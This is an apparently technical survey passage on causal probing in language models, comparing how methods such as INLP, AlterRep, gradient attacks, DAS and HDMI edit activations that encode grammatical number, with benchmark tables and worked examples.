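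| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Best setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 | ε = 0.112 |
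| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 8 directions |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 33 directions |

The running text of an earlier version gives INLP's completeness as 0.3503, but the table gives 0.3308. The table must be right, because only its figure yields the reported reliability of 0.464. The standard errors are all below 0.002, but they appear to cover only the choice of test sentences and not the variation from retraining the probes.

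AlterRep is clearly the best method here. Its edit fully shifts the validation probe's prediction to the intended value and does only slightly more damage to the nearby noun than the removal methods do. The attacks are nearly as complete, but their selectivity is poor. If the probe for the nearby noun gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 before the edit, a selectivity of 0.40 would correspond to a drop to 0.36, making "plural" the more likely label. With AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72, "singular" would drop only to about 0.65. These scores are averages, so the same score could come from a mix of sentences with no damage and sentences with a complete reversal.

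A selectivity of 0.78 is hard to interpret because 81.5% of the nearby nouns in the test set are singular. Suppose the validation probe was certain and correct before an edit, and the edit destroyed all information about the nearby noun and left the probe answering "singular" with full confidence every time. That edit would be perfectly selective on sentences with a singular noun and completely unselective on the rest, so it would score 0.815, more than any method in the table. An edit that left the probe at 50% every time would score 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether INLP and RLACE mostly preserved the nearby noun's number or partly erased it while pushing the probe toward "singular". Separate averages for singular and plural nouns would settle this.

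AlterRep's best setting is also surprising, because α = 0.1 is enough for perfect completeness here, whereas Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues used α = 4. If α means the same in both studies, the edited activation is nearly what INLP would leave, plus a weak but consistent signal for the new value. This is uncertain because the appendix's formula for AlterRep multiplies the whole activation instead of only its component along w. The formula is probably a misprint, but if the code does the same, the two values of α are not comparable.

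### Other layers and other models

The ranking reverses in earlier layers of BERT. The three attacks are the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep leads only in layers 10 to 12. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the attacks are more reliable than the linear methods in every layer. For the final layers, Canby and colleagues report these reliability scores, having tested only three methods on the two larger models to save computing time:

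| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

FGSM does far better outside BERT. One reason may be where the models store the nearby noun's number. GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right and predict the verb from the token just before it, which in these sentences is the nearby noun. BERT has to copy the number of both nouns to the mask from other positions. A noun's number may be harder to disturb at the noun's own position than at the mask, where it is a copy.

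Canby and colleagues suggest that the middle layers encode number nonlinearly, which would put linear methods at a disadvantage there. Activations before the final layer still pass through several nonlinear steps, so the model need not encode the information linearly. By the end, the information must be in a form that a nearly linear output stage can use to predict a word. The results for BERT and Pythia-160M fit this explanation. In Pythia-160M, the linear methods do better in the first and last layers than in between. The results for GPT-2 do not fit, because INLP and AlterRep become much less reliable in its final layer. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't fully support their explanation.

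Another possible explanation for the main result is that the validation probe favors the attacks. The attacks target a neural network, and the validation probe is often one too, so both might rely on the same nonlinear features and neglect linear ones. When Canby and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison for BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes, the order of the methods stayed much the same. The largest difference was that AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank, because a linear edit does more damage to the features a linear probe uses. The kind of validation probe therefore does not explain the main result.

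It remains unclear whether the attacks succeed because they are nonlinear. They also search for a new edit for every activation, while AlterRep always works along the same few directions. Attacking a linear probe, as Davies and colleagues recommended, would help to separate the two explanations. The benchmark contains no nonlinear removal method, so all the nonlinear methods it tests are counterfactual.

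Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number at the mask barely affected BERT's verb choice up to layer 8. If they are right, BERT does not yet depend on number at the mask in most of the layers where the attacks score highest. A validation probe can still detect the number in those layers, so the edit can be scored. But even a highly reliable edit at layer 4 may not change the verb, because later layers can retrieve the number again from the unedited token "boy".

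### Do better scores go with larger effects?

An edit could in principle score well on a validation probe without changing the model's behavior. Canby and colleagues checked for this by passing the edited final-layer activation to the part of the model that predicts words. They measured how far accuracy on the verb form fell from its original level, which was 98.62% for BERT. No later layer can restore the subject's number, so the result depends only on the edited activation.

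The most complete methods had the largest effects. At suitable settings, AlterRep and the attacks made the models choose the wrong verb form almost every time. By Tucker, Qian and Levy's criterion, these edits therefore affect the probe and the model in roughly the same way. This is the study's best evidence that completeness scores reflect real effects on the model.

The comparison between removal and counterfactual methods is less informative. A perfect counterfactual edit reverses the model's choice of verb in every sentence and brings accuracy down to almost 0. A perfect removal leaves the model without information about the subject. If the model then guesses, its accuracy will be about 50%, and if it always picks the singular verb, about 70%, because 69.8% of the subjects are singular. A perfect removal should therefore lower accuracy by at most 29 to 49 points, compared with nearly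 99 for a perfect counterfactual edit. Part of the link between the scores and the effects thus comes from the difference between the two kinds of edit. Comparing one method at different strengths avoids this problem, and for most methods the effect grows as reliability rises.

The attacks have their largest effect at a higher ε than the most reliable one. Above the most reliable ε, completeness is close to perfect, but selectivity keeps falling. A researcher who chose ε by looking for the biggest change in the verb would therefore do unnecessary damage to the nearby noun. Canby and colleagues propose choosing the setting with validation probes before looking at the model's output. This is probably the most useful practical advice in the paper, since earlier studies tended to use either the strongest possible edit or the one with the fewest side effects.

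### Does removal fail as such?

Canby and colleagues concluded from the BERT results alone that counterfactual interventions are more complete and more reliable than removal in every layer. They suggested that the most serious faults in causal probing come from removal, not from the approach in general. INLP and AlterRep test this claim most cleanly because they use the same kind of classifiers. If both use the same number of classifiers, they leave the same remainder hₙ, and AlterRep only adds a signal for the new value, but completeness rises from 0.33 with INLP to 1.00 with AlterRep.

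AlterRep finds no more of the concept than INLP does, but it adds a signal that outweighs the trace left behind. This is an advantage if the aim is to change the model's behavior. But the two scores also compare the probe's output with different ideals, and the ideal for removal is hard to reach.

After a perfect removal, a probe should give singular and plural equal probability. Canby and colleagues derive this ideal in an appendix from the fact that causal probing involves no retraining. A new classifier trained on edited activations without any information about number would learn to predict the overall proportions, here about 70% singular, so its ideal would be those proportions. A validation probe should instead measure what the model encodes, and a model that encodes nothing about number provides no basis for favoring either value.

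The validation probe was not trained on activations without information about grammatical number, so nothing in its training makes it predict 50/50 on them. Suppose a linear validation probe computes θ·h + b, and INLP happens to delete exactly the direction θ. The sum is then b for every sentence, so the probe can't distinguish singular from plural subjects, but it predicts 50/50 only if b is 0. If b is 1.6, it assigns "singular" a probability of 83% every time, and completeness is 0.34, close to INLP's actual score of 0.33.

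This shows that a score of 0.33 is compatible with both complete erasure and a strong trace of the original value, because the formula penalizes any confident answer, right or wrong. It doesn't show that INLP erased the subject's number in BERT. Measuring whether the validation probe's answer still depends on the original number would distinguish the two cases. Moving each activation to the overall average along θ, as LEACE does, would not solve the problem either. If the sum is 4 for singular subjects and −4 for plural ones, the average in this test set is again about 1.6.

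One defense of the uniform ideal is that such activations are new to BERT too, and it still has to produce an output. If BERT treats an activation without number as singular, the edit has in effect set the subject to singular, and an experimenter should want to know that. But this depends on how BERT handles the activation, and a validation probe with its own value of b may handle it differently.

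The results with linear validation probes suggest that INLP's low score is at least partly due to information it failed to remove. In BERT's final layer, INLP and RLACE have higher completeness and lower selectivity when the validation probe is linear. We would expect this if some information about the subject survives in a nonlinear form that only the neural network probe can use, which would also agree with the kernel experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues. However, a neural network can also make odd predictions on unfamiliar activations, and the score doesn't distinguish this from recovering information that survived.

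The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the later version of the study. INLP is more reliable than AlterRep in the final layer of all three Pythia models, by a small margin in the smallest and by more than 0.2 in the other two. In GPT-2, INLP almost fails, with a reliability of 0.11, but RLACE is more reliable than AlterRep. AlterRep's large advantage over removal is therefore specific to BERT, at least in the final layer. The attacks remain more reliable than every linear method in the other four models, whether the method removes the concept or reverses it.

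Better removal methods than INLP and RLACE are also available. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that LEACE and mean projection, the latter a single-direction method from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, remove information in a more targeted way. Canby and colleagues tested neither. Both methods aim to do less damage to other information, so they might improve selectivity, but they are still linear and their completeness would be scored against the same uniform ideal.

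### How much one agreement task can show

The benchmark uses two concepts with two values each, and only one of the concepts measures selectivity. An edit that ruined BERT's representation of the verb's tense or the sentence's topic would lose no points unless it also changed the number of the nearby noun. The nearby noun's number is a demanding test because it is the same kind of property as the subject's number and is correlated with it. But an edit that passes this test could still have damaged other concepts.

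Canby and colleagues chose a simple task because all five models solve it almost perfectly and grammar dictates which concept should matter. They leave concepts with more values and tasks with several relevant concepts to later work. Their formulas allow for both, and *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to more kinds of grammatical sentences. The removal test would be harder to pass in one respect for a concept with many values, because the validation probe would have to spread its probability evenly over all of them.

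## CausalGym: steering grammatical predictions along one direction

A validation probe reads the edited activation, so a good score doesn't show whether the model uses what the edit changed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) instead runs the rest of the model and measures how the edit changes its next-word prediction. It makes the same kind of edit along directions chosen by seven methods. A probe's direction can score well on this benchmark only if the model's output depends on it, so the benchmark directly tests the assumption that the model uses what a probe can decode.

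### The sentence pairs

CausalGym has 29 tasks. Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of them from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of English grammar tests, and added one on gender agreement. Each task consists of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

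Four tasks test agreement, as in this example. Seven concern words that need another word earlier in the sentence, such as "any", which needs a negation. Another eight involve long-distance dependencies. For example, after "I know that the uncle grabbed", the verb still needs an object such as "him", but after "I know what the uncle grabbed" the sentence can end. The other ten depend on how the model groups the words. For example, "The lawyers lost the plans" can end there, but "While the lawyers lost the plans" needs a main clause.

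SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, too few to train on. Arora and colleagues therefore split the items into regions, such as the subject and the preposition, and recombined them. For each task they sampled 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs and used every pair in both directions, which gives 400 training and 100 test examples. No test sentence appears in the training set.

Within a pair, only the tested feature changes, so the distractor "senators" stays the same. Since each pair runs in both directions, every distractor appears equally often with a singular and a plural subject. This removes the correlation between the subject's number and the distractor's number, which misled the probes in the toy case.

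CausalGym uses nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on the tasks rises with size from 62% to 89% (chance is 50%).

### Copying one coordinate

Call the sentence that the model is processing the base, b, and the other member of the pair the source, s. Let f(b) and f(s) be their activations at the same layer and position. For a direction a of length 1, the edited activation is

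f\*(b, s) = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

This one-dimensional interchange intervention replaces the base's value along a with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to a unchanged. The source determines the size of the edit, so there is no strength setting to tune. Arora and colleagues think one dimension should be enough because every feature in the benchmark has just two values.

In the toy case, the two coordinates encode the number of the subject and of the nearby noun, so "The author near the senators" is (1, −1) and "The authors near the senators" is (−1, −1). Copying along (1, 0) turns the first activation into the second. Along the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6), the base has the value 0.2 and the source −1.4, so the edit subtracts 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) and produces (−0.28, −1.96). The subject is now weakly plural, and the nearby noun's coordinate has moved by 0.96, although it was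 the same in both sentences.

### Seven ways to choose the direction

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find concepts spread over several neurons. They illustrated it with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units combines both inputs, and it outputs "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8.

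The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first hidden value from the second run into the first doesn't have the intended effect of changing the first input to 1, because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54 and the network still outputs "false". If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, we get the second run's values, 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

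DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and works out what the algorithm would output after a given swap. DAS then keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts the rotation until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Later versions also learn how many dimensions to copy (Boundless DAS) or where in the input to intervene (HyperDAS), according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026).

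In CausalGym, the rotation reduces to one direction a, and the desired output is the correct next word for the source, yₛ:

min over a of −Σ log pₐ(yₛ | b, s)

The sum runs over the training examples, and pₐ is the model's next-word distribution after the swap along a. For the example pair, DAS looks for the direction along which the swap makes "are" most probable after "The author near the senators". It starts from a random direction and takes 100 training steps.

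The other six methods do not use the model's output. In the table, μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two classes, such as singular and plural, and Σ is their covariance matrix, assumed to be the same for both.

| Method | Direction | Needs class labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | weights of a classifier that separates the classes | yes |
| Difference in means | μ₁ − μ₂ | yes |
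| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) | yes |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | direction in which the activations vary most | no |
| k-means | line between the centres of two automatically found clusters | no |
| Random | random vector | no |

Marks and Tegmark earlier used difference in means to shift LLaMA-2 models between judging statements true and false, by adding the whole vector to the activation or subtracting it. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reproduced their intervention results to within 0.03. CausalGym uses only the direction of the difference-in-means vector. Because each training pair contributes one sentence to each class, this vector is the average difference between the activations of the two sentences in a pair.

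### The log odds-ratio

Arora and colleagues score an edit by how far it shifts the odds between the two candidate words. With y_b as the correct next word for the base, the score is

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(yₛ | b) × pₐ(yₛ | b, s) / pₐ(y_b | b, s) ]

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the edit, and 0.2 and 0.6 after it. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the edit is 8, and the ratio of "are" to "is" after it is 3, so the score is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. An edit with no effect scores 0.

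The best region to edit differs between layers. Early layers hold the subject's number at "author", and later layers hold it closer to the end of the sentence. Arora and colleagues therefore find a direction for the last token of every region in every layer. They average the score over the test examples, take the highest-scoring region in each layer, and average these maxima over the layers. If a two-layer model scored 4 at "author" and 1 at "senators" in the first layer, and 0.5 and 3 in the second, its overall score would be (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

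Choosing the best region on the test data could inflate the scores, though probably not by much, since random directions score only 0.01 in the largest model.

The formula uses only the probabilities of the two candidate words. An edit that left "is" at 0.0002 and "are" at 0.0006 would also score 3.2, even though the model would now assign almost all the probability to other words. The log odds-ratio also has no upper limit and keeps rising if the edit overshoots its target, whereas completeness is highest when the edit reaches the target.

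### Control-task selectivity

DAS is trained on the output, so it may succeed by finding any direction that pushes the output towards the required word. The toy case suggests how, because its slanted direction turned a difference in the subject's number into a shift of another coordinate, and that coordinate might affect any word in the vocabulary.

To measure this flexibility, Arora and colleagues adapted a test for probes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). An accurate probe may have found information in the activations, or it may have memorized which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random part-of-speech label and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. On activations from ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones.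 A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, respectively. They called the difference between real and random accuracy selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence about what ELMo's activations encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this comparison as a baseline for probes.

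CausalGym's control task replaces the real next words with "dog" and "give". The classes stay the same, so all singular subjects might now be paired with "dog" and all plural ones with "give". DAS learns a new direction using these words. The other methods don't use the next word, so their directions stay the same. Control-task selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task, with the same maximum over regions and average over layers.

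This control is easier than Hewitt and Liang's original, in which probes had to memorize a label for each word. DAS can still use the real distinction between singular and plural, and only the output is arbitrary. A high control score therefore shows that DAS can connect the concept to unrelated words, not that it missed the concept.

### DAS has the largest effect but loses on the control

These are the averages over all 29 tasks for the largest model. The last row is a full swap, which copies the source's whole activation instead of one coordinate:

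| Method | Effect (log odds-ratio) | Control-task selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Full swap | 4.20 | 4.36 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of the linear probe, but it scores lower than both the probe and difference in means on control-task selectivity. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from training on the model's outputs.

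CausalGym reports the full swap only in an appendix, but the results support this conclusion. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in the "senators" example, the full swap scores 4.56, DAS 4.93 and the probe 4.16. Intervening on a single probe direction thus has about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction. DAS has little room to do better on this task.

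DAS's large lead comes from other tasks. One uses sentences like "The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen with a new microwave", where inserting "who was" before "brought" changes which word should follow. The 6.9B model chooses correctly only 57% of the time. The full swap scores 4.00, while DAS scores 16.65, meaning DAS shifts the odds by a factor of about 17 million. The model's own response to the source sentence is much weaker, so most of this effect is overshoot.

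The comparison also changes with the size of the model:

| Model | DAS effect | Probe effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-in-means selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
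| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has two to three and a half times the effect of the probe at every size. On control-task selectivity, it leads in the smallest models and ties with the probe at 70M. The probe is ahead from 160M upwards, and difference in means overtakes DAS at 1.4B. DAS gets better at the arbitrary control task as models grow, possibly because it has more dimensions to search.

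Which method is more selective depends on the kind of task, a difference that isn't visible in the averages. In the 6.9B model, the probe has the higher control-task selectivity on 19 of the 29 tasks, including all the tasks on agreement and on words like "any". DAS has the higher selectivity on nine of the ten tasks that depend on how the model groups the words. On these tasks, a single probe direction often has much less effect than the full swap. For "While the lawyers lost the plans", the probe direction scores 2.52 and the full swap scores 5.42.

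DAS and the probe locate features in largely the same places in the model, though their effects differ greatly in size. Arora and colleagues mapped the effects of both methods in the 1B model on sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which allows "any" as the next word. Information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle ones and to "landed" in the later ones. Early in training, it moved more directly to the last word, and the intermediate steps appeared later.

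### Are "dog" and "give" arbitrary?

The probe's control-task selectivity is higher than its effect on the real task, which is possible only if its score on the control task is negative. This is probably because "give" is a verb that is grammatical after "The authors near the senators" but not after "The author near the senators". A swap from singular to plural should therefore make "give" more likely relative to "dog". If the control task happens to assign "dog" to the plural, the model's knowledge of grammar shifts its predictions away from the arbitrary labels, which lowers the control score and raises selectivity.

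The largest gain occurs with sentences like "What the young man did was", which calls for a verb, and "What the young man ate was", which does not. In the 6.9B model, the probe has an effect of 4.53 on this task and a control-task selectivity of 10.39. Leaving out this task and its longer variant lowers the probe's average selectivity from 3.79 to about 3.3, still well above the 2.5 for DAS, so the choice of words distorts the scores but does not cause the reversal.

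*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a similar objection to Hewitt and Liang's original control tasks. Those tasks rely on the assumption that the activations contain nothing about the random labels, so any success in predicting the labels must come from the probe. The paper tested a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

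In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used a different control when studying GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. They kept CausalGym's log odds-ratio but trained the control version of DAS on the same sentence pairs with the two correct answers swapped. This avoids introducing unrelated words that have their own grammar. However, the control's answers now contradict the model's grammar on every task, so a low control score is less surprising.

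### Why regularized probes work and LDA fails

LDA uses the same labels as the probe and difference in means, yet it barely beats a random direction. The probe also does much worse without regularization, a penalty on large weights. When Arora and colleagues tuned the probe on the 70M model, its effect was 1.72 without a penalty and 2.70 with the best penalty on squared weights. They left the reason open.

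Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, offer an explanation, worked out for probes that predict a number by least squares. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on each component is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can receive a huge weight because of a tiny, accidental covariance. The probe still predicts well. But swapping along its direction does almost nothing, because the base and the source have nearly the same value there. The penalty keeps the denominator from approaching zero.

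Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by swapping one person's represented birth year for another's. Swapping along the unpenalized probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitable penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of DAS, and reduced the angle between the probe's direction and that of DAS from 85 to 26 degrees. However, they chose the penalty by its effect on the model's output, and their theory does not cover the classifiers used in CausalGym.

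It fits LDA better. With two classes, LDA gives the same direction as an unpenalized least-squares probe trained on the class labels, since multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also divides by the variance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that the direction that best separates two classes generally differs from the direction between their averages.

Regularization may also explain a conflict with earlier work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that difference in means affected the output significantly more than logistic regression (the usual linear probe) or LDA. In CausalGym the probe does better, but only because it is regularized. In the three models used for tuning, unregularized probes scored 0.85, 1.77 and 1.72, while difference in means scored 1.04, 1.80 and 2.12.

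### Damage to other concepts goes unmeasured

Neither of CausalGym's scores measures whether an edit disturbed another concept. For example, the full swap has the highest control-task selectivity in the table, though it would normally be among the least selective edits by Canby and colleagues' measure.

The benchmark cannot penalize the full swap for collateral damage because the nearby noun is the same in both sentences of a pair. Testing for such damage would need a source such as "The authors near the senator" and a check that the nearby noun stays plural after the edit. The benchmark doesn't penalize one-dimensional edits for this damage either. The slanted edit in the toy case exaggerated the nearby noun's number, but this would affect the CausalGym score only if it changed the odds between "is" and "are".

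Unlike the selectivity of Canby and colleagues, control-task selectivity therefore measures how much a method's effect depends on the model's own link between a feature and the words that go with it.

A large effect on the output also does not guarantee that the edit changed the intended concept. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in BERT that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swaps in this subspace had the predicted effect every time. But they could split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that encoded which two words the sentence contained, rather than the relation between them.

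Later studies have mostly used CausalGym's method to study grammar. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a follow-up, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), applied DAS to the 6.9B Pythia model and found evidence that seven constructions with a displaced word, such as questions with "what", share a representation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses CausalGym's swap and score but trains only on sentences that the model handles correctly. CausalGym's averages, by contrast, include tasks on which even the 6.9B model is close to guessing.

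Boguraev and Mahowald also tested whether directions carry over to new constructions. They trained DAS on simple sentences like "I saw what she got" and applied the learned direction to sentences with two joined verbs, such as "I saw what she went back and got". The direction worked better on the longer sentences that the model treated as more acceptable. This pattern is harder to produce by fitting arbitrary outputs than a good score on more sentences of the same kind, but the test does not measure side effects.

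*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* comes closer to measuring them. It compares directions only at edit strengths that change the model's next-word predictions on a set of neutral sentences by the same small amount, so a direction can't score higher just by disturbing the model more in general. But the paper cautions that matched edits may still differ in how much they disrupt the task itself.

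## The same scores on decoder models: an intervention without a probe

Validation probes can measure damage to a second concept, which CausalGym does not score. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, by Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, uses 12 of CausalGym's 29 tasks and the Wikipedia agreement sentences. It scores edits using Canby and colleagues' measures of completeness, selectivity and reliability. It tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, both decoder models, which process text from left to right.

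The paper also introduces Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), an edit that needs no probe. AlterRep and the gradient attacks all require a classifier trained for each concept. Khorasani and colleagues object that the boundary such a classifier learns between singular and plural may not match the way the model uses number. HDMI instead uses the model's output head, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every word. Since the model's predictions come from this matrix, an edit built from it cannot rely on a feature that only a probe can detect, and its quality doesn't depend on the quality of a probe.

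### How HDMI edits an activation

The output head gives each word a score called a logit, w·h + b, where h is the final activation and w is the word's own row of weights. A higher logit means a higher probability. To change the subject of "The key [MASK] on the table" from singular to plural, HDMI works as follows:

1. Choose a source token that fits the current value ("is") and a target token that fits the new one ("are").
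2. Compute the margin, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
3. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation, and add α times this gradient to the activation.
4. Repeat step 3 until K steps are complete, then let the model finish its computation from the edited activation.

At an earlier layer, the gradient has to pass back through all the layers in between. In the final layer, the margin is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so its gradient is the same at every point:

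d = w(are) − w(is)

The K steps therefore equal one addition, h′ = h + Kα·d, which raises the margin by Kα‖d‖². Khorasani and colleagues used α = 1 and K = 30 in the final layer, so every sentence with the same pair of words gets the same shift, 30d, however strongly the model preferred "is" beforehand.

Unlike the attacks, HDMI has no limit ε on the size of the edit. Suppose that in the toy case the output head uses only the first coordinate, with weights (1, 0) for "is" and (−1, 0) for "are". Then d is (−2, 0), and 30 steps move the activation (1, −1) to (−59, −1). The nearby noun's coordinate doesn't change, and any sensible probe now classifies the subject as plural, even though plural subjects in this example have a first coordinate of −1.

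A concept can also have several acceptable continuations. For example, HDMI can raise "are" and "were" together and lower "is" and "was" by using the sum of the rows for the first pair minus the sum of the rows for the second pair.

### Why the edit also lowers the old word

Khorasani and colleagues prove that raising only the logit of "are", though simpler, is a worse way to change the model's preference between the two words. An edit of length at most ε in the final layer can increase the margin by at most ε‖d‖, and a step along d achieves this. The best step for raising "are" alone is along w(are), and it increases the margin by only ε‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between d and w(are).

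This matters because the two words' weights have much in common. Suppose the weights are (3, −1) for "are" and (3, 1) for "is", where the shared 3 represents everything that makes a present-tense verb likely. A step of length 1 along w(are) raises the logit of "are" by 3.16, but it also raises that of "is" by 2.53, so the margin grows by only 0.63. A step of length 1 along d raises "are" by 1 and lowers "is" by 1, so the margin grows by 2. If cos θ is negative, a step along the target row raises the source's logit more than the target's. The paper's example is a source row that is exactly twice the target row.

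For Llama on the Wikipedia sentences, dropping the source word from the objective reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity at 0.81. The theorem is about the choice between two words, not completeness or selectivity, and the probe scores are needed to connect that choice with the subject's number.

### What the edit had to preserve

Khorasani and colleagues trained their validation probes much as Canby and colleagues did, on separate data in which the targeted concept and the concept to be preserved were roughly independent. The probes were linear or had one hidden layer.

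On the Wikipedia sentences, the concept to preserve is again the number of the nearby noun, but with a third value, "none", for sentences without such a noun. Canby and colleagues measured selectivity only on sentences with such a noun, which excluded about 83% of their test sentences. If the new test set has the same mix and includes those sentences, an edit after which the probe always predicted "none" would have a selectivity of about 0.83. The selectivity scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

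For the CausalGym tasks, the concept to preserve is the type of the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens: "of", "in", "with" or "by", another one, or none. This test is easy to pass. In "The author near the senators", an edit could damage the number of "senators" without penalty as long as a probe still predicted the type of preposition correctly. On four of the 12 tasks, every method has a selectivity of 1.0000 on both models. These tasks use relative clauses, or sentences like "John walked because", and may contain no preposition. If so, a probe that always predicts "none" would give every edit a selectivity of 1, and reliability would depend on completeness alone.

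### Results by task

The table shows reliability scores, with Llama's first and Pythia-70M's second. "Reflexive" tasks test the choice between words such as "himself" and "themselves", and "displaced word" tasks use sentences such as "I know what the uncle grabbed".

| Task | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia agreement | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
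| Verb agreement, prepositional phrase | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.92 |
| Verb agreement, relative clause | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 1.00 |
| Reflexive, prepositional phrase | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.40 / 0.76 |
| Reflexive, relative clause | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.66 |
| Subordinate clause, prepositional phrase | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.41 |
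| Subordinate clause, relative clause | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.51 |
| Cleft ("What the young man did was") | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Displaced word, hierarchy | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Displaced word, subject | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.95 / 0.30 |

On another displaced-word task, with a prepositional phrase, AlterRep scores 0.77 on Llama, beating HDMI. On Pythia-70M, the two attacks score about 0.61, slightly ahead of HDMI. Every method scores near the maximum on Llama in the remaining two tasks, on gender and on the word "any".

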